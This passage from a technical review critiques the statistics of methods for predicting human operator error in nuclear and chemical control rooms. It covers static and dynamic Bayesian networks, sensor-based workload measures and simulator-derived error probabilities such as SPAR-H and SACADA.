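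In the table below, precision is the share of predicted failures that occurred, and recall is the share of actual failures that the model predicted. The area under the curve (AUC) again measures how well the model ranks the runs by risk. The last two rows were calculated for this report from the paper's published results, for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
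| TAN network | 89.5% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 0.934 |
| Naive Bayes | 87.6% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 0.921 |
| Stepwise logistic regression | 86% | 76.9% | 71% | 0.93 |
| Predict failure in scenario 3 and success otherwise | 82% | 65% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Always predict success | 72% | None predicted | 0% | 0.50 |

A rule that uses only the scenario classifies 82% of runs correctly and catches as many failures as the network. The network raises fewer false alarms: 3.5 in a test set of 82 runs, compared with about ten for the rule. A supervisor who had to respond to every alert would notice the difference. But most of the network's 89.5% accuracy comes from knowing which fault the researchers had set.

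Scenario 1 also raises the overall accuracy, because only about one run in 87 failed there. If the network was right in 99% of those runs, it must have been right in about 85% of the runs in scenarios 2 and 3, where the simple rule is right in 74%. The paper doesn't report results for each scenario separately, although these would best show whether behaviour predicts failure when everyone faces the same fault.

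The comparison with logistic regression is close. A gap of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy is about three runs in a test set of 82, and the AUCs are practically equal. The two models may also have been tested differently, because the paper describes the 1,000 random divisions of the data only for the networks. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for the stepwise regression are identical to those of an earlier regression with all the inputs. Repeating the division 1,000 times makes the results depend less on any one division, but the data still come from the same 87 people, and the paper reports averages without their spread.

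These figures don't show whether the probabilities are right. In the invented example, naive Bayes gave a risk of 0.89 when the correct figure was 0.67. Both are above 50%, so either would give the same accuracy. Amazu and colleagues do not report a calibration test.

### Which inputs carried the information

To rank the inputs, Amazu and colleagues used mutual information, which is the average drop in entropy about the outcome once an input is known:

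| Input | Mutual information with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 0.26 |
| Scenario | 0.20 |
| Acknowledgements | 0.08 |
| Screens opened | 0.05 |
| Response time | 0.04 |
| Group | 0.01 |

With 23 failures in 82 runs, the initial entropy is about 0.59, so the number of alarms removes 44% of the uncertainty and the scenario removes 34%. These shares can't be added together, because scenario 3 is both the hardest scenario and the one with the alarm flood. The paper does not report how much uncertainty the alarm count removes once the scenario is known, which would be more useful.

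The top two inputs also describe the plant more than the operator, though the alarm count partly reflects the operator's behaviour, because more alarms go off when the operator acts late. The inputs that record only the operator's actions, such as acknowledging alarms and opening screens, have much lower scores.

Reaction time is missing from the ranking because the program found no cut point for it that helped to predict failure. Amazu and colleagues conclude that it has no discernible connection with error. This may go too far, because the program analyzed all three scenarios together, and reaction time refers to a nitrogen valve in two of them and to cooling water in the third. Combining the scenarios could hide an effect that is present in only one of them.

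Response time has a similar problem, because its meaning depends on the scenario. In scenario 2, it is the delay before the operator switches to the backup, while in scenario 3, a long time means that the operator kept the reactor under control for longer. The regression has one coefficient for both meanings. That coefficient is negative, so a longer response time goes with a lower risk of failure, which makes sense for scenario 3 but little sense for scenario 2. A TAN network can handle this better, because an arrow from scenario to response time gives each scenario its own table for response time.

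The researchers also tried adding questionnaire scores to the regression. The stepwise procedure then kept the scenario, the response time, the participants' ratings of their own workload and a score for how well they thought they had understood the situation. It dropped the number of alarms, and neither training nor familiarity was significant. Accuracy was 84%, slightly lower than without the questionnaires. This supports the decision to rely on logs, especially as participants filled in these two questionnaires after each run. Many of them must have known by then how it had gone, and those who had failed would probably report a poor understanding of the situation.

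### Whether more support prevented failures

The network can also estimate the chance of success for each group and scenario. The last row gives the logistic regression's estimates for scenario 3:

| | Group 1: plain alarms, paper procedures | Group 2: prioritised alarms, paper procedures | Group 3: prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | Group 4: as group 3, with AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
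| Scenario 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Scenario 3 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Scenario 3, by regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The two models give different results for the hardest scenario. The network estimates that the group with the AI adviser did worse there than groups 2 and 3, while the regression estimates that it did best. This is probably because the regression has a single coefficient for "group", numbered 1 to 4, so its estimates can only rise or fall steadily with each level of support and cannot peak at group 2. The network treats the groups as four separate categories, so its estimates are more believable here.

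Even so, the evidence for most of these differences is weak. The clearest difference is in scenario 3, between the failure rates of group 1 and group 2, which had prioritised alarms (p = 0.034). If priorities made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But Amazu and colleagues ran 96 tests comparing neighbouring groups on many measures, and they mention no correction for the number of tests. About five would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. They also write that on-screen procedures increased the error rate in scenario 3, although their test found no significant difference between groups 2 and 3 (p = 0.56).

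The AI adviser helped group 4 react sooner and clear the pressure alarm sooner than group 3 in scenarios 1 and 2, with p-values that round to zero. The two groups' failure rates did not differ significantly in any scenario.

The questions that researchers asked during each run may have affected these comparisons. They were meant to assess participants' awareness of the situation, and included which of two alarms to check first and why the pressure alarm had gone off. Such questions could prompt an operator to think about the cause. Most groups were questioned at around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experiment data* that group 4 was instead questioned immediately after specific actions, and that some of its questions were about the AI adviser. Groups 1 to 3 may therefore have had a little help that group 4 did not.

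### The untested claim about missing data

Amazu and colleagues argue for using Bayesian networks in control rooms in large part because the networks tolerate missing inputs. But they don't report removing an input and measuring how much worse the predictions became, as Henriksen and colleagues did with blood tests.

The researchers replaced six missing values of "accuracy" with 0. This measure is a squared difference between the operator's setting and the recommended one, so 0 means a perfect setting. If the values were missing because the operator never touched the control, the replacement recorded the worst performance as the best. Six values out of 261 runs would not change much, but in a live system the same rule would lower the estimated risk just when an operator failed to act.

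The number of procedures opened was also missing for groups 1 and 2, because the simulator could record it only for groups 3 and 4, who had the procedures on screen. These values are missing at random, since whether they are missing depends only on the group, so a network could leave them blank and still learn from groups 3 and 4. The paper lists the count as an input but omits it from the ranking of inputs, and does not explain what the network received for groups 1 and 2.

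The published table of success rates allows a rough check of how the network would perform without any readings of behaviour or alarms. The rates are the network's predictions when its only inputs are the scenario and the group. They give an accuracy of about 82% and an AUC of about 0.88, compared with 89.5% and 0.934 with all the inputs. The two lower figures are slightly optimistic because they are calculated on the same runs that produced the rates. Without the readings, the network would lose about 40% of its advantage in accuracy over always predicting success, provided the gaps were unrelated to failure.

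In a real control room, the scenario is more likely to be the missing input. The researchers knew which fault they had set, but an operator in a plant is still trying to identify it. The network could sum over the three scenarios, weighting each by its probability given the alarm count and the other readings. Nobody has published how well it predicts failure when the scenario is unknown. It would also have no probability table for a fault outside the three.

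### Prediction after the event

The study's main limitation is that it did not test early warning. The model predicts the outcome using data from the whole run, including some events that happen after the operator has already failed. The alarm count is the most serious example. In scenario 3, a run fails when the high-high temperature alarm goes off, and the count includes every alarm in the plant. A failed run therefore has at least one alarm that a successful run cannot have, and probably several more caused by the overheating.

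The response time in scenario 3 is also nearly the same as the outcome. It marks the operator's last action before the temperature surges, and an operator who lasts the full 18 minutes has succeeded. When the network uses this value, its input already contains part of the result it is predicting.

A live system would have data only on the events so far. Five minutes into scenario 2, an operator who has not switched to the backup has no response time yet. That missing value is one of the best warning signs, so the model would need an input such as "has not switched after five minutes", with its own probability table, instead of summing out the response time. The alarm count would also need separate tables for different times, because ten alarms in two minutes are a worse sign than ten in fifteen. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are static and plan to work on dynamic ones.

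A smaller concern is that the paper does not mention keeping each person's three runs together when dividing the data into training and test sets. If the program divided the runs at random, about 90% of the test runs came from someone who also had a run in the training data. A model that has learned those people's habits, such as opening many screens, can then do better on the test than it would with new operators. The effect is probably small, because none of the inputs identifies a person, but putting all of a person's runs in the same set would easily avoid it.

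Amazu and colleagues have published the simulator logs with the time of each event, so the data for a better test already exist. Other researchers could recalculate the inputs as they stood after three, five and eight minutes, test the network on people whose data were not used to train it, and delete readings to see how its predictions change. Scenario 2 would be a good place to start, because the switch to the backup is a single logged action and its absence is easy to detect. That scenario has only about 15 failures, though, so the results would be rough.

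## Following an operator's state over time in nuclear control rooms

The formaldehyde network uses totals from a whole run, so it cannot be used to give warnings during the run. A dynamic Bayesian network updates its estimate whenever a reading arrives and still gives an estimate when a reading is missing. In March 2026, researchers in China published one that tracks the stress, attention and awareness of nuclear operators. It relies partly on wearable sensors, so its value in a control room depends on how well those sensors measure an operator's state and how often they fail.

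### Predicting and correcting

A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same variables at regular time steps and adds arrows from one step to the next. Naderpour, Lu and Zhang define it with two ordinary networks in *The Explosion at Institute*. The first gives the starting probabilities. The second covers two neighbouring steps and the arrows between them, and the computer repeats it for as many steps as needed. Their network tracks hazards at a chemical plant in West Virginia, where a runaway reaction killed two employees in 2008. A plant has gauges for temperature and pressure, but nothing measures an operator's overload directly, so a network has to infer it from signs such as slow responses.

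Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability that an operator is overloaded is 0.20. An overloaded operator stays overloaded for another minute with probability 0.8, and a normal one becomes overloaded with probability 0.1. Operators acknowledge alarms late in 70% of overloaded minutes and 20% of normal ones. Each minute, the network takes two steps:

1. **Predict the next state.** Before any new reading, the probability of overload is 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.24.
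2. **Correct it with the reading.** If the operator acknowledges an alarm late, Bayes' rule gives (0.24 × 0.70) / (0.24 × 0.70 + 0.76 × 0.20) = 0.525.

In general, if Sₜ is the state at time t and eₜ is the reading,

P(Sₜ | e₁, …, eₜ) ∝ P(eₜ | Sₜ) × Σ P(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁) × P(Sₜ₋₁ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁),

summed over the possible values of Sₜ₋₁. The sum is the prediction, and the first factor is the correction. In a minute without a reading, the network skips the correction:

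| Minute | Acknowledgement | Predicted overload | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late | 0.24 | 0.525 |
| 2 | No reading | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | No reading | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | On time | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The late acknowledgement still affects the estimate three minutes later. If there had been no reading in minute 1 either, the same prompt response in minute 4 would have lowered the estimate to 0.14.

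These networks usually assume that the next state depends only on the present one. In such a model, an operator who has been overloaded for half an hour has the same chance of recovering in the next minute as one who has been overloaded for a minute, which ignores fatigue. The networks also usually assume that the chances of moving between states stay the same over time, although a calm operator is much more likely to become overloaded just after a reactor shuts down than in a quiet hour. Adding an arrow from the alarm rate to the next state would fix this second problem. If a flood of alarms raised the chance of becoming overloaded from 0.1 to 0.4, the first predicted probability of overload, before any reading from the operator, would be 0.48 instead of 0.24.

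Repeated readings can also cause double counting, as in naive Bayes. Two late acknowledgements in a row raise the probability of overload to 0.75, even if both were late only because the operator was on the phone.

### What to show when the readings stop

Without readings, the estimate in the example follows the rule p → 0.1 + 0.7p. Whatever its starting value, it moves towards 0.33, the long-run share of time that an operator with these probabilities spends overloaded. The distance from 0.33 halves about every two minutes, so after ten minutes the last reading hardly affects the estimate.

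This calculation is reasonable provided the outage has nothing to do with the operator's state, but it can produce strange alerts. With a threshold of 0.40, the alert triggered by the late acknowledgement in minute 1 disappears after three minutes without readings, even though nobody has checked on the operator. With a threshold of 0.30, six minutes without readings trigger an alert for an operator who responded on time in minute 1, because the overload probability rises from 0.11 to above 0.30.

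A display should therefore show the age of the evidence next to the estimate, for example "0.43, last reading two minutes ago". An alert should stay on until a new reading or a colleague clears it. In this example, only 12% of the last reading's effect remains after about six minutes. The display should then show the operator's state as unknown, because 0.33 on its own would look like a measurement of moderate risk.

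The right cut-off depends on how quickly operators become overloaded and recover. Those rates are hard to estimate because researchers need a record of when each operator was overloaded, and they usually have to rely on questionnaires for this.

### The 2026 situation awareness framework

In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) estimate nuclear operators' situation awareness, meaning how well they notice what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. They started with 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2007 to 2021, chosen because they mention a failure to notice or understand something. Five experts rated 11 performance shaping factors (PSFs) in each report from 1 to 5, with 5 as the most favourable. The factors are teamwork, training, procedures, interface, task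 complexity, automation, organisation, available time, work environment, attention and stress.

If a report did not mention a factor, the experts entered 0. This is a missing value, but a statistics program treats it as a rating worse than "very poor". In the 11 example reports printed in the paper, 66 of the 121 ratings are 0. These zeros can create false links between factors. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.46 between stress and task complexity. A recalculation from the 11 examples gives 0.83 with the zeros included, but 0.17 for the five reports that rate both factors. Five reports are far too few for a reliable figure, but the published correlation may partly reflect which factors investigators tend to mention together.

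The researchers used the statistics and expert opinion to design the graph. Training, teamwork, procedures and other slow-changing factors stay fixed during a task, while stress and attention change from one time step to the next. Experts compared the importance of the factors, and the researchers converted these judgements into probability tables. They used sensors to estimate how likely stress and attention were to change, measuring stress by skin conductance and attention by pupil size.

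The sensor data came from a simulator experiment with 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, working in teams of two or three. The scenario lasted about 25 minutes and simulated the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets reactor coolant leak into the steam system. The researchers paused it twice to give participants a test called SAGAT, which consists of factual questions such as whether the pressure is rising. Afterwards, participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire called SART.

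Over ten time steps, the network's probability of adequate awareness fell from 0.778 to 0.762. The paper compares this probability with SAGAT scores at four points and finds an average difference of about 2%. This is weak evidence of accuracy because neither measure changed much. If the network had stayed at its starting value of 0.778, the average difference would have been only 0.7%. The network did reproduce the slight decline in the scores, but the experiment could not show whether it would detect an operator losing track of the accident.

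A separate neural network predicts the SART answers from the 11 factors. Its mean error was 14.3% across all the items and 13.8% for overall awareness. For an operator whose overall score is 5, the prediction is typically off by about 0.7. With data from successive phases of the scenario, the error was 16.5%. The predictions of the changing factors were off by 45.1%. This is a serious weakness for a live system, which has to follow those factors.

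A model can have a low percentage error without being able to tell operators apart, because predicting the average for everyone also works well when most people give similar scores. One alternative that Chen and colleagues tested had an error of 14.8% but explained only 34% of the variation in scores. Their main network explained 83%, but they tested it by leaving out one case at a time, so the training data probably still included the tested person's teammates from the same run.

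### Training, stress and the direction of the evidence

Chen and colleagues conclude that poor training and high stress contribute most to loss of awareness. When they assumed a loss of awareness and calculated backwards, the probability of poor training rose by 18.7% and that of high stress by 16.4%. Attention had the next largest change, at 9.3%.

The finding on training is partly circular. The guide for scoring the event reports lists "improper operation" and "alarm not verified" as signs of poor training, so many mistakes would lower the training score whatever their cause. Ten of the 11 example reports have a training rating, and none is above 2, but the paper gives the average as above 3.5, so the examples may not be typical. The probability tables also include the experts' views on which factors matter, which the backward calculation largely reproduces.

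Percentage increases can also give a misleading ranking. In one time step, the probability of poor training rises by 175%, from 0.04 to 0.11, but short available time (0.18) and high task complexity (0.19) are both more probable. An investigator looking for the most likely problem would check those two first.

### Whether a questionnaire can stand in for errors

The framework did not run live. The neural network predicts SART answers, which participants gave only after a run ended, and Chen and colleagues list a real-time display as future work. A live version would also need someone to rate teamwork, procedures and the other factors that no sensor measures.

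More importantly, the researchers compared their estimates with questionnaires rather than with operators' errors. Self-ratings are a poor substitute, because people who have missed something often do not know it. Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues warn in *Application of Eye Tracking for Measurement and Evaluation in Human Factors Studies* (2017) that workload ratings can also depend on whether the task went well. SAGAT is better because its questions have right and wrong answers. But an operator who understands the plant can still press the wrong button, and a confused operator can get the right result by following a good procedure.

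To turn awareness into a human error probability (HEP), the network would need one more table. The study did not measure the values for this table, so suppose, with invented numbers, that operators fail at a task with probability 0.01 when their awareness is adequate and 0.10 when it is not. The decline in the probability of adequate awareness from 0.778 to 0.762 would then raise the HEP from 0.030 to 0.031, which is too small a change for a supervisor to act on.

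Workload scores have a similar problem. *Behavioral indicators*, a conference paper on nuclear control rooms, points out that existing methods detect changes in workload but leave the investigator to decide when it is excessive. It proposes looking instead for changes in how operators behave.

### Adding a diagnosis of the plant

An operator's risk of error also depends on what has gone wrong in the plant. In *A dynamic risk-informed framework for emergency human error prevention in high-risk industries* (2025), Xiao, Qi and colleagues combined a Bayesian network of human factors with a neural network that diagnoses faults from plant data. They demonstrated the framework on emergency scenarios for a gas-cooled reactor, where it estimated human error probabilities, traced likely causes and suggested actions from the emergency procedures. In *NuHF-Claw* (2026), Xiao, Tong and colleagues report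 that the diagnosis uses 33 readings from a reactor simulator.

Automatic diagnosis could identify which fault has occurred, an input the formaldehyde network would lack in a real plant. But the 33 readings describe the reactor, not the operator. Because the diagnosis can also be wrong, the Bayesian network should receive the probability of each fault. For example, if the diagnosis gives a 70% chance of a fault that crews mishandle 2% of the time and a 30% chance of one they mishandle 10% of the time, the combined HEP is 0.044. Treating the likelier fault as certain would give 0.02.

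*NuHF-Claw*, published in April 2026 by the same group, still describes current human reliability models as "predominantly offline". The group's newer system, which they tested on a simulator, runs a computer model of an operator's thinking alongside the plant simulator and uses a language model to help estimate the human error probability. If the risk is too high, the system requires human approval before acting on an automated suggestion. Simulating an operator can show that a screen takes too long to find, but not that the person on shift slept badly.

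### Workload from speech, alarms and logs

Speech is one source of information about the individual operator. The Halden workload study mentioned earlier, *An Investigation of Speech Features, Plant System Alarms, and Operator–System Interaction* (Braarud, Bodal and colleagues, 2020), combined it with alarms and logs. Six crews of three operators went through 12 scenarios in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and each operator rated their own workload every two minutes. The researchers then tested whether machine learning models could predict the ratings.

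The best model was right 67% of the time using all the data, 63% using only speech and 61% using only alarms and interaction logs. A plant would have to decide whether the six percentage points gained by adding speech to the logs justify recording everything operators say. The most useful features of speech were pitch, loudness and speed of articulation. Models for individual operators averaged 72% but ranged from 39% to 98%, so a plant could not assume that the method would work for any particular person.

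Overall accuracy hides the result that matters most for safety. Braarud (2019), in *Dynamic estimation of operator cognitive workload from operators’ speech and human-system-interface logs*, a set of slides with preliminary results, shows how the 67% breaks down:

| Model's estimate | Operator rated workload low | Operator rated it medium | Operator rated it high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 | 69 | 8 |
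| Medium | 80 | 212 | 25 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model recognised high workload in only one of 34 intervals. Always guessing "medium" would have been right 51% of the time. High ratings were rare, so a model could miss nearly all of them and still have good overall accuracy.

A dynamic Bayesian network could treat the model's output as uncertain evidence of workload. According to the counts in the table, the model estimated "medium" in 74% of high-workload intervals and 56% of the others. If high workload is treated as overload, a "medium" estimate would raise the probability in the overload example from 0.24 to 0.29, and a "low" estimate would reduce it to 0.14. Both are much weaker evidence than the hypothetical late acknowledgement, which raised the probability to 0.525.

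Even these figures may be too optimistic for a new crew, because Braarud split the data at random instead of holding out whole crews for testing.

### Eye tracking and brain activity

Sensors on or near the operator could detect workload that does not show in speech or logs. In *Dynamic assessment of control room operator's cognitive workload using Electroencephalography (EEG)*, Iqbal measured brain activity with a single dry electrode during simulated faults in a chemical plant. The power of theta waves (4 to 7 cycles per second) rose with workload and helped identify moments when the operator's understanding of the process did not match what the plant was doing.

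EEG worked less well for sorting workload into levels. Srinivasan, Iqbal and Srinivasan recorded ten participants in 81 trials and trained a decision tree on 438 task records (*Fusion of Eye-Tracking and Electroencephalography (EEG) Based Metrics*, 2023). Accuracy was 45% with EEG alone and about 69% with EEG, pupil and gaze data together. A model meant to work for any operator reached about 67%. The journal version, *Multi-class classification of control room operators’ cognitive workload* (Iqbal, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2024), sorts workload into low, medium and high and reports that combining the sensors improved accuracy by up to 22%.

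With three equally common levels, guessing would be right a third of the time, so EEG alone adds little. If the eye tracker failed, a system built on both sensors would lose most of its advantage over guessing. Srinivasan and colleagues give good reasons for using two sensors, including noise and the effects of movement, but one sensor is a useful backup for the other only if it is accurate enough alone.

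A larger study also supports eye tracking. *Using eye tracking for live measures of workload* (2015) tested 48 refinery operators on a simulated crude oil process and found that pupil size and blink rate followed changes in workload. Pupil size also distinguished between easier and harder scenarios, which a standard workload questionnaire did not. This supports measuring the eyes directly, although task difficulty is not the same as error.

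### How often the sensors fail

Published accuracy usually describes the data that survived. The losses vary widely, and they are hard to compare because some studies count people while others count samples:

| Study | Setting | Data lost or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Chemical plant simulation, ten people | 438 task records, where six tasks in each of 81 trials would give 486 |
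| Kovesdi and colleagues | Full-scale nuclear simulator, two crews | All but three eye-tracking scenarios |
| Hutt, Stewart and colleagues, in *Feasibility of Longitudinal Eye-Gaze Tracking in the Workplace* | Workplaces of 20 people, over two weeks | About 70% of eye-tracking samples |
| *Mind the road* | Driving simulator, 27 people | One EEG channel in six people |
| *The speed and phase of locomotion dictate saccade probability* | Walking experiment, 37 people | Data from 18 people, leaving 19 with complete records |

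Srinivasan and colleagues do not explain the 48 missing records. Some may never have existed, because the researchers say only that six tasks were typical. In the nuclear simulator, Kovesdi and colleagues lost some recordings because of a loose connector. They had to discard others because operators were explaining their opinions aloud, which changed where the operators looked.

In the driving study, the full EEG cap had enough electrodes that when one failed, the researchers could estimate its signal from neighbouring electrodes. The smaller mobile system had too few electrodes for this, and a single-electrode device has no others to estimate from.

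A working control room adds problems that researchers cannot easily fix. For *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (2022), Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues fitted sensors to three operators of Australia's electricity grid during training and live shifts. They chose heart monitoring over EEG because it was less intrusive and less sensitive to movement. They put the electrodes on the operators' wrists instead of their chests for comfort, but rubbing against the desk spoiled parts of the recording. Hair and prescription glasses interfered with the eye tracker. When a device needed recalibrating or restarting, the researchers had to wait until the session ended because the operators were busy running the grid.

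In the overload example, a reading loses 83% of its effect after five minutes. If a sensor gives a valid reading in 30% of minutes, as in the workplace study, and the gaps are random, there is a 17% chance at any moment that the last five minutes contain no reading. Real gaps would probably be longer, because a slipped electrode or a badly placed pair of glasses stays that way until somebody adjusts it. Alarm and action logs do not depend on anything the operator wears, so a live network could use them as its main source of data and add sensor readings when they are available.

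## Turning simulator records into error probabilities: Halden and SACADA

Alarm logs and sensors can supply a live network's evidence, but filling in its probability tables takes records of how often crews fail under known conditions. Plants produce few such records because serious events are rare. In a simulator, instructors can put a dozen crews through the same accident and write down the conditions beforehand.

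The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, first looked for human error data in event reports. Chang and Franklin (2018), in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*, describe HERA, a project in which researchers reanalysed real events at nuclear plants involving serious human performance problems. Each event took about a month to analyse, because the original reports contained little about human performance and the analysts had to supplement or guess the missing details. The project had covered about 20 events when the NRC ended it in 2011. Like the MATA-D accident database, HERA lacked the counts needed to calculate a human error probability (HEP). The NRC then turned to the simulators in which licensed operators train.

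### Updating SPAR-H with fifteen simulator runs

In 2014, Groth and colleagues showed how a few simulator runs can correct an HEP from SPAR-H, the multiplier method. The data came from an experiment the Halden Reactor Project ran in 2010 on an American plant's training simulator. Each of four crews was to face a total loss of feedwater (the water that carries heat from the reactor through the steam generators), a complex steam generator tube rupture immediately afterwards, a loss of cooling to the reactor coolant pumps' seals, and a basic tube rupture. One crew missed a scenario because the simulator failed, which left 15 runs.

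Groth's team rated the eight SPAR-H factors for each run. They gave every crew in a scenario the same ratings, so the 15 runs cover four of the 19,440 possible combinations.

For each combination, the unknown HEP is p. The prior is a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). Analysts can think of α as a number of past failures and α + β as a number of past attempts. Groth and colleagues set α to 0.5 and choose β so that the mean equals the SPAR-H estimate. (For HEPs above 0.5, they fix β instead.) The likelihood is the binomial formula for x failures in n attempts:

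P(x failures | p) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Multiplying the two gives a posterior that is again a beta distribution, with parameters α + x and β + n − x. The update therefore needs only addition. For the complex tube rupture, it runs as follows:

1. Time was barely adequate (multiplier 10), stress high (2), complexity moderate (2) and the procedures poor (5). SPAR-H gives an HEP of 0.167.
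2. The prior with this mean has α = 0.5 and β = 2.4975, equivalent to half a failure in three attempts.
3. Three of the four crews failed to isolate the damaged steam generator and control its pressure within 40 minutes.
4. The posterior has α = 3.5 and β = 3.4975, and its mean is 3.5 / 6.9975 = 0.50.

Data from four crews leave the HEP very uncertain. A new calculation from this posterior gives a 90% chance that it lies between 0.21 and 0.79.

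The experimenters also added the 40-minute limit. The definition used in risk assessment has no such limit, and under it only one crew failed, which gives an HEP of 0.21. The same four runs can therefore give an HEP of 0.21 or 0.50, depending on what counts as a failure.

### When the prior outweighs the crews

The crews changed the estimate for the complex tube rupture because its prior was worth only three attempts. The other priors carry far more weight:

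| Scenario | SPAR-H estimate | Weight of the prior, in attempts | Crews that failed | Updated HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feedwater | 0.001 | 500 | 0 of 4 | 0.00099 |
| Complex tube rupture | 0.167 | 3 | 1 of 4, or 3 of 4 with the time limit | 0.21 or 0.50 |
| Loss of seal cooling | 1.00 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Basic tube rupture | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.0001 |

The weights follow from fixing α at 0.5. To have a mean of 0.0001, the prior has to represent half a failure in 5,000 attempts that nobody observed. If all three crews had failed the basic tube rupture, the updated HEP would still have been only 3.5 / 5,003 = 0.0007. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that a few runs can hardly move this kind of prior when errors are rare, and they recommend comparing it with other priors.

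The choice of prior affects the estimate even when the prior is weak. Crews failed in three of four attempts at the complex tube rupture. A prior with the same mean of 0.167 but the weight of 30 attempts would give an HEP of 0.24, while a flat prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, would give 0.67.

Groth and colleagues overstate the support for SPAR-H when they say that the data agree with it in the other three scenarios and make its estimates more credible. If the true HEP for the loss of feedwater were 0.2, or 200 times the SPAR-H estimate, there would still be a 41% chance that all four crews would succeed. The agreement on seal cooling is also weak evidence, because the raters worked from a summary that included the outcomes, and they classed the available time as inadequate, which makes the HEP 1 by definition.

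### What SACADA records

It takes thousands of attempts to meaningfully update the probability of a rare error. The NRC is trying to collect them with SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), software for running operator training. The plant that helped develop it has used it since 2012, and plant staff enter the data as part of their normal work. Chang and Franklin explain that plants would not have put resources into the software unless it benefited training.

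Instructors divide each simulated malfunction into tasks. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) lists 14 tasks for one version of a tube rupture, from reporting the alarm to ending the emergency injection of water. The instructors choose the type of mental work each task requires, such as detection or diagnosis, and describe the conditions using about 29 factors, including workload and the state of the alarm board. They usually do this after a dry run and before the first crew starts. Each crew then gets one of four ratings for each task, from outstanding to unsatisfactory.

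By July 2017, the SACADA database contained 26,153 attempts at 2,155 tasks, according to Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018) in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*. Only 209 attempts (0.8%) were unsatisfactory. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from such totals, because they mix different conditions, some of which may be more common in training than in real operation. "Unsatisfactory" is also a training standard, which may differ from the definition of failure in a risk assessment.

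### Blank and uneven entries

Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago (2018), in *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities*, worked with a similar extract, in which 1,022 of the 2,012 tasks had no type. They left those tasks out because they built a separate network for each type.

| Type of task | Attempts | Unsatisfactory | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left blank | 12,993 | 70 | 0.54% |
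| Monitoring and detection | 2,771 | 16 | 0.58% |
| Diagnosis and response planning | 5,485 | 39 | 0.71% |
| Manipulation of controls | 3,463 | 47 | 1.36% |
| External communication | 1,072 | 15 | 1.40% |

The blanks do not look random. Across the whole table, crews failed 0.91% of the attempts with a recorded type and 0.54% of those without one. Perhaps instructors took more care to classify difficult tasks. Leaving out the blanks does no harm if they depend only on conditions that the networks include, but Nelson and colleagues do not report checking whether they do.

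SACADA also lacks data on how often successful crews were rushed or distracted. Staff record such causes of poor performance on a second worksheet, but they complete it only for the two lowest ratings. The number of successful crews who were distracted is needed to estimate how much distraction affects the risk of failure. Suppose crews fail 0.8% of attempts and 20% of the failures involve distraction. If 2% of successful crews were also distracted, a distracted crew has a 7.5% chance of failing. If 20% were, the chance is 0.8%, the same as for crews overall.

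When a crew succeeded, Nelson and colleagues entered 0 for every cause, such as distraction, so a network trained on those entries would give any distracted crew a 100% chance of a poor rating. This doesn't affect their HEPs, because they use the causes only in a separate network for improving training. But it seriously limits live use, because the recorded conditions are the same for every crew that attempts a task. Researchers can therefore learn from SACADA which tasks are hard, but not which crew is about to struggle.

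Kim and colleagues note that a task can cover a single instruction or several steps of a procedure, and that instructors may divide the same malfunction differently in different scenarios. Dividing a step into three tasks triples the number of attempts even if crews make no more mistakes. Nelson and colleagues ask for clearer rules on defining tasks, choosing factors and rating performance.

### From SACADA counts to an HEP

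In the networks that Nelson and colleagues built, arrows run from the conditions to the kinds of error, such as a problem with an alarm or an indicator. Each combination of conditions starts with a prior HEP, which the software updates:

HEP = (prior HEP × weight + failures) / (weight + attempts)

This is the same update as in the Halden study, with the weight in place of α + β. But Nelson and colleagues set the weight to 0.001 attempts, so the data override the prior almost completely. In their example, the prior is 0.0057 and one crew in 12 fails. The table compares their weight with the weight the Halden study's rule would give. Apart from the 0.083, the results are new calculations.

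| Weight of the prior | HEP after no failures in 12 | HEP after one failure in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 attempts (Nelson and colleagues) | 0.0000005 | 0.083 |
| 88 attempts (the Halden study's rule) | 0.0050 | 0.015 |

With the tiny weight, one crew's mistake raises the HEP by a factor of more than 100,000. Twelve successes are far too few to show that crews fail less than once in a million attempts. The heavier prior gives more plausible results here, but it could hide a real problem, as it would have in the basic tube rupture.

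Most combinations have no trials. Kim and colleagues put the number of possible combinations between 60,000 and 3 million, depending on the type of task. The data that Nelson and colleagues used contain 548 combinations across all four types. Nelson and colleagues argue that the priors are a problem only for combinations without trials, and that instructors can add those combinations to future scenarios. But nearly every combination lacks trials, and plants cannot run enough scenarios to cover them.

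Their case study estimates the chance that a crew fails to start "feed and bleed", an emergency way to cool the reactor by injecting water and releasing it through relief valves. They add the HEPs of the steps involved:

0.0033 + 0.0 + 0.0530 + 0.0011 + 0.0039 = 0.0613

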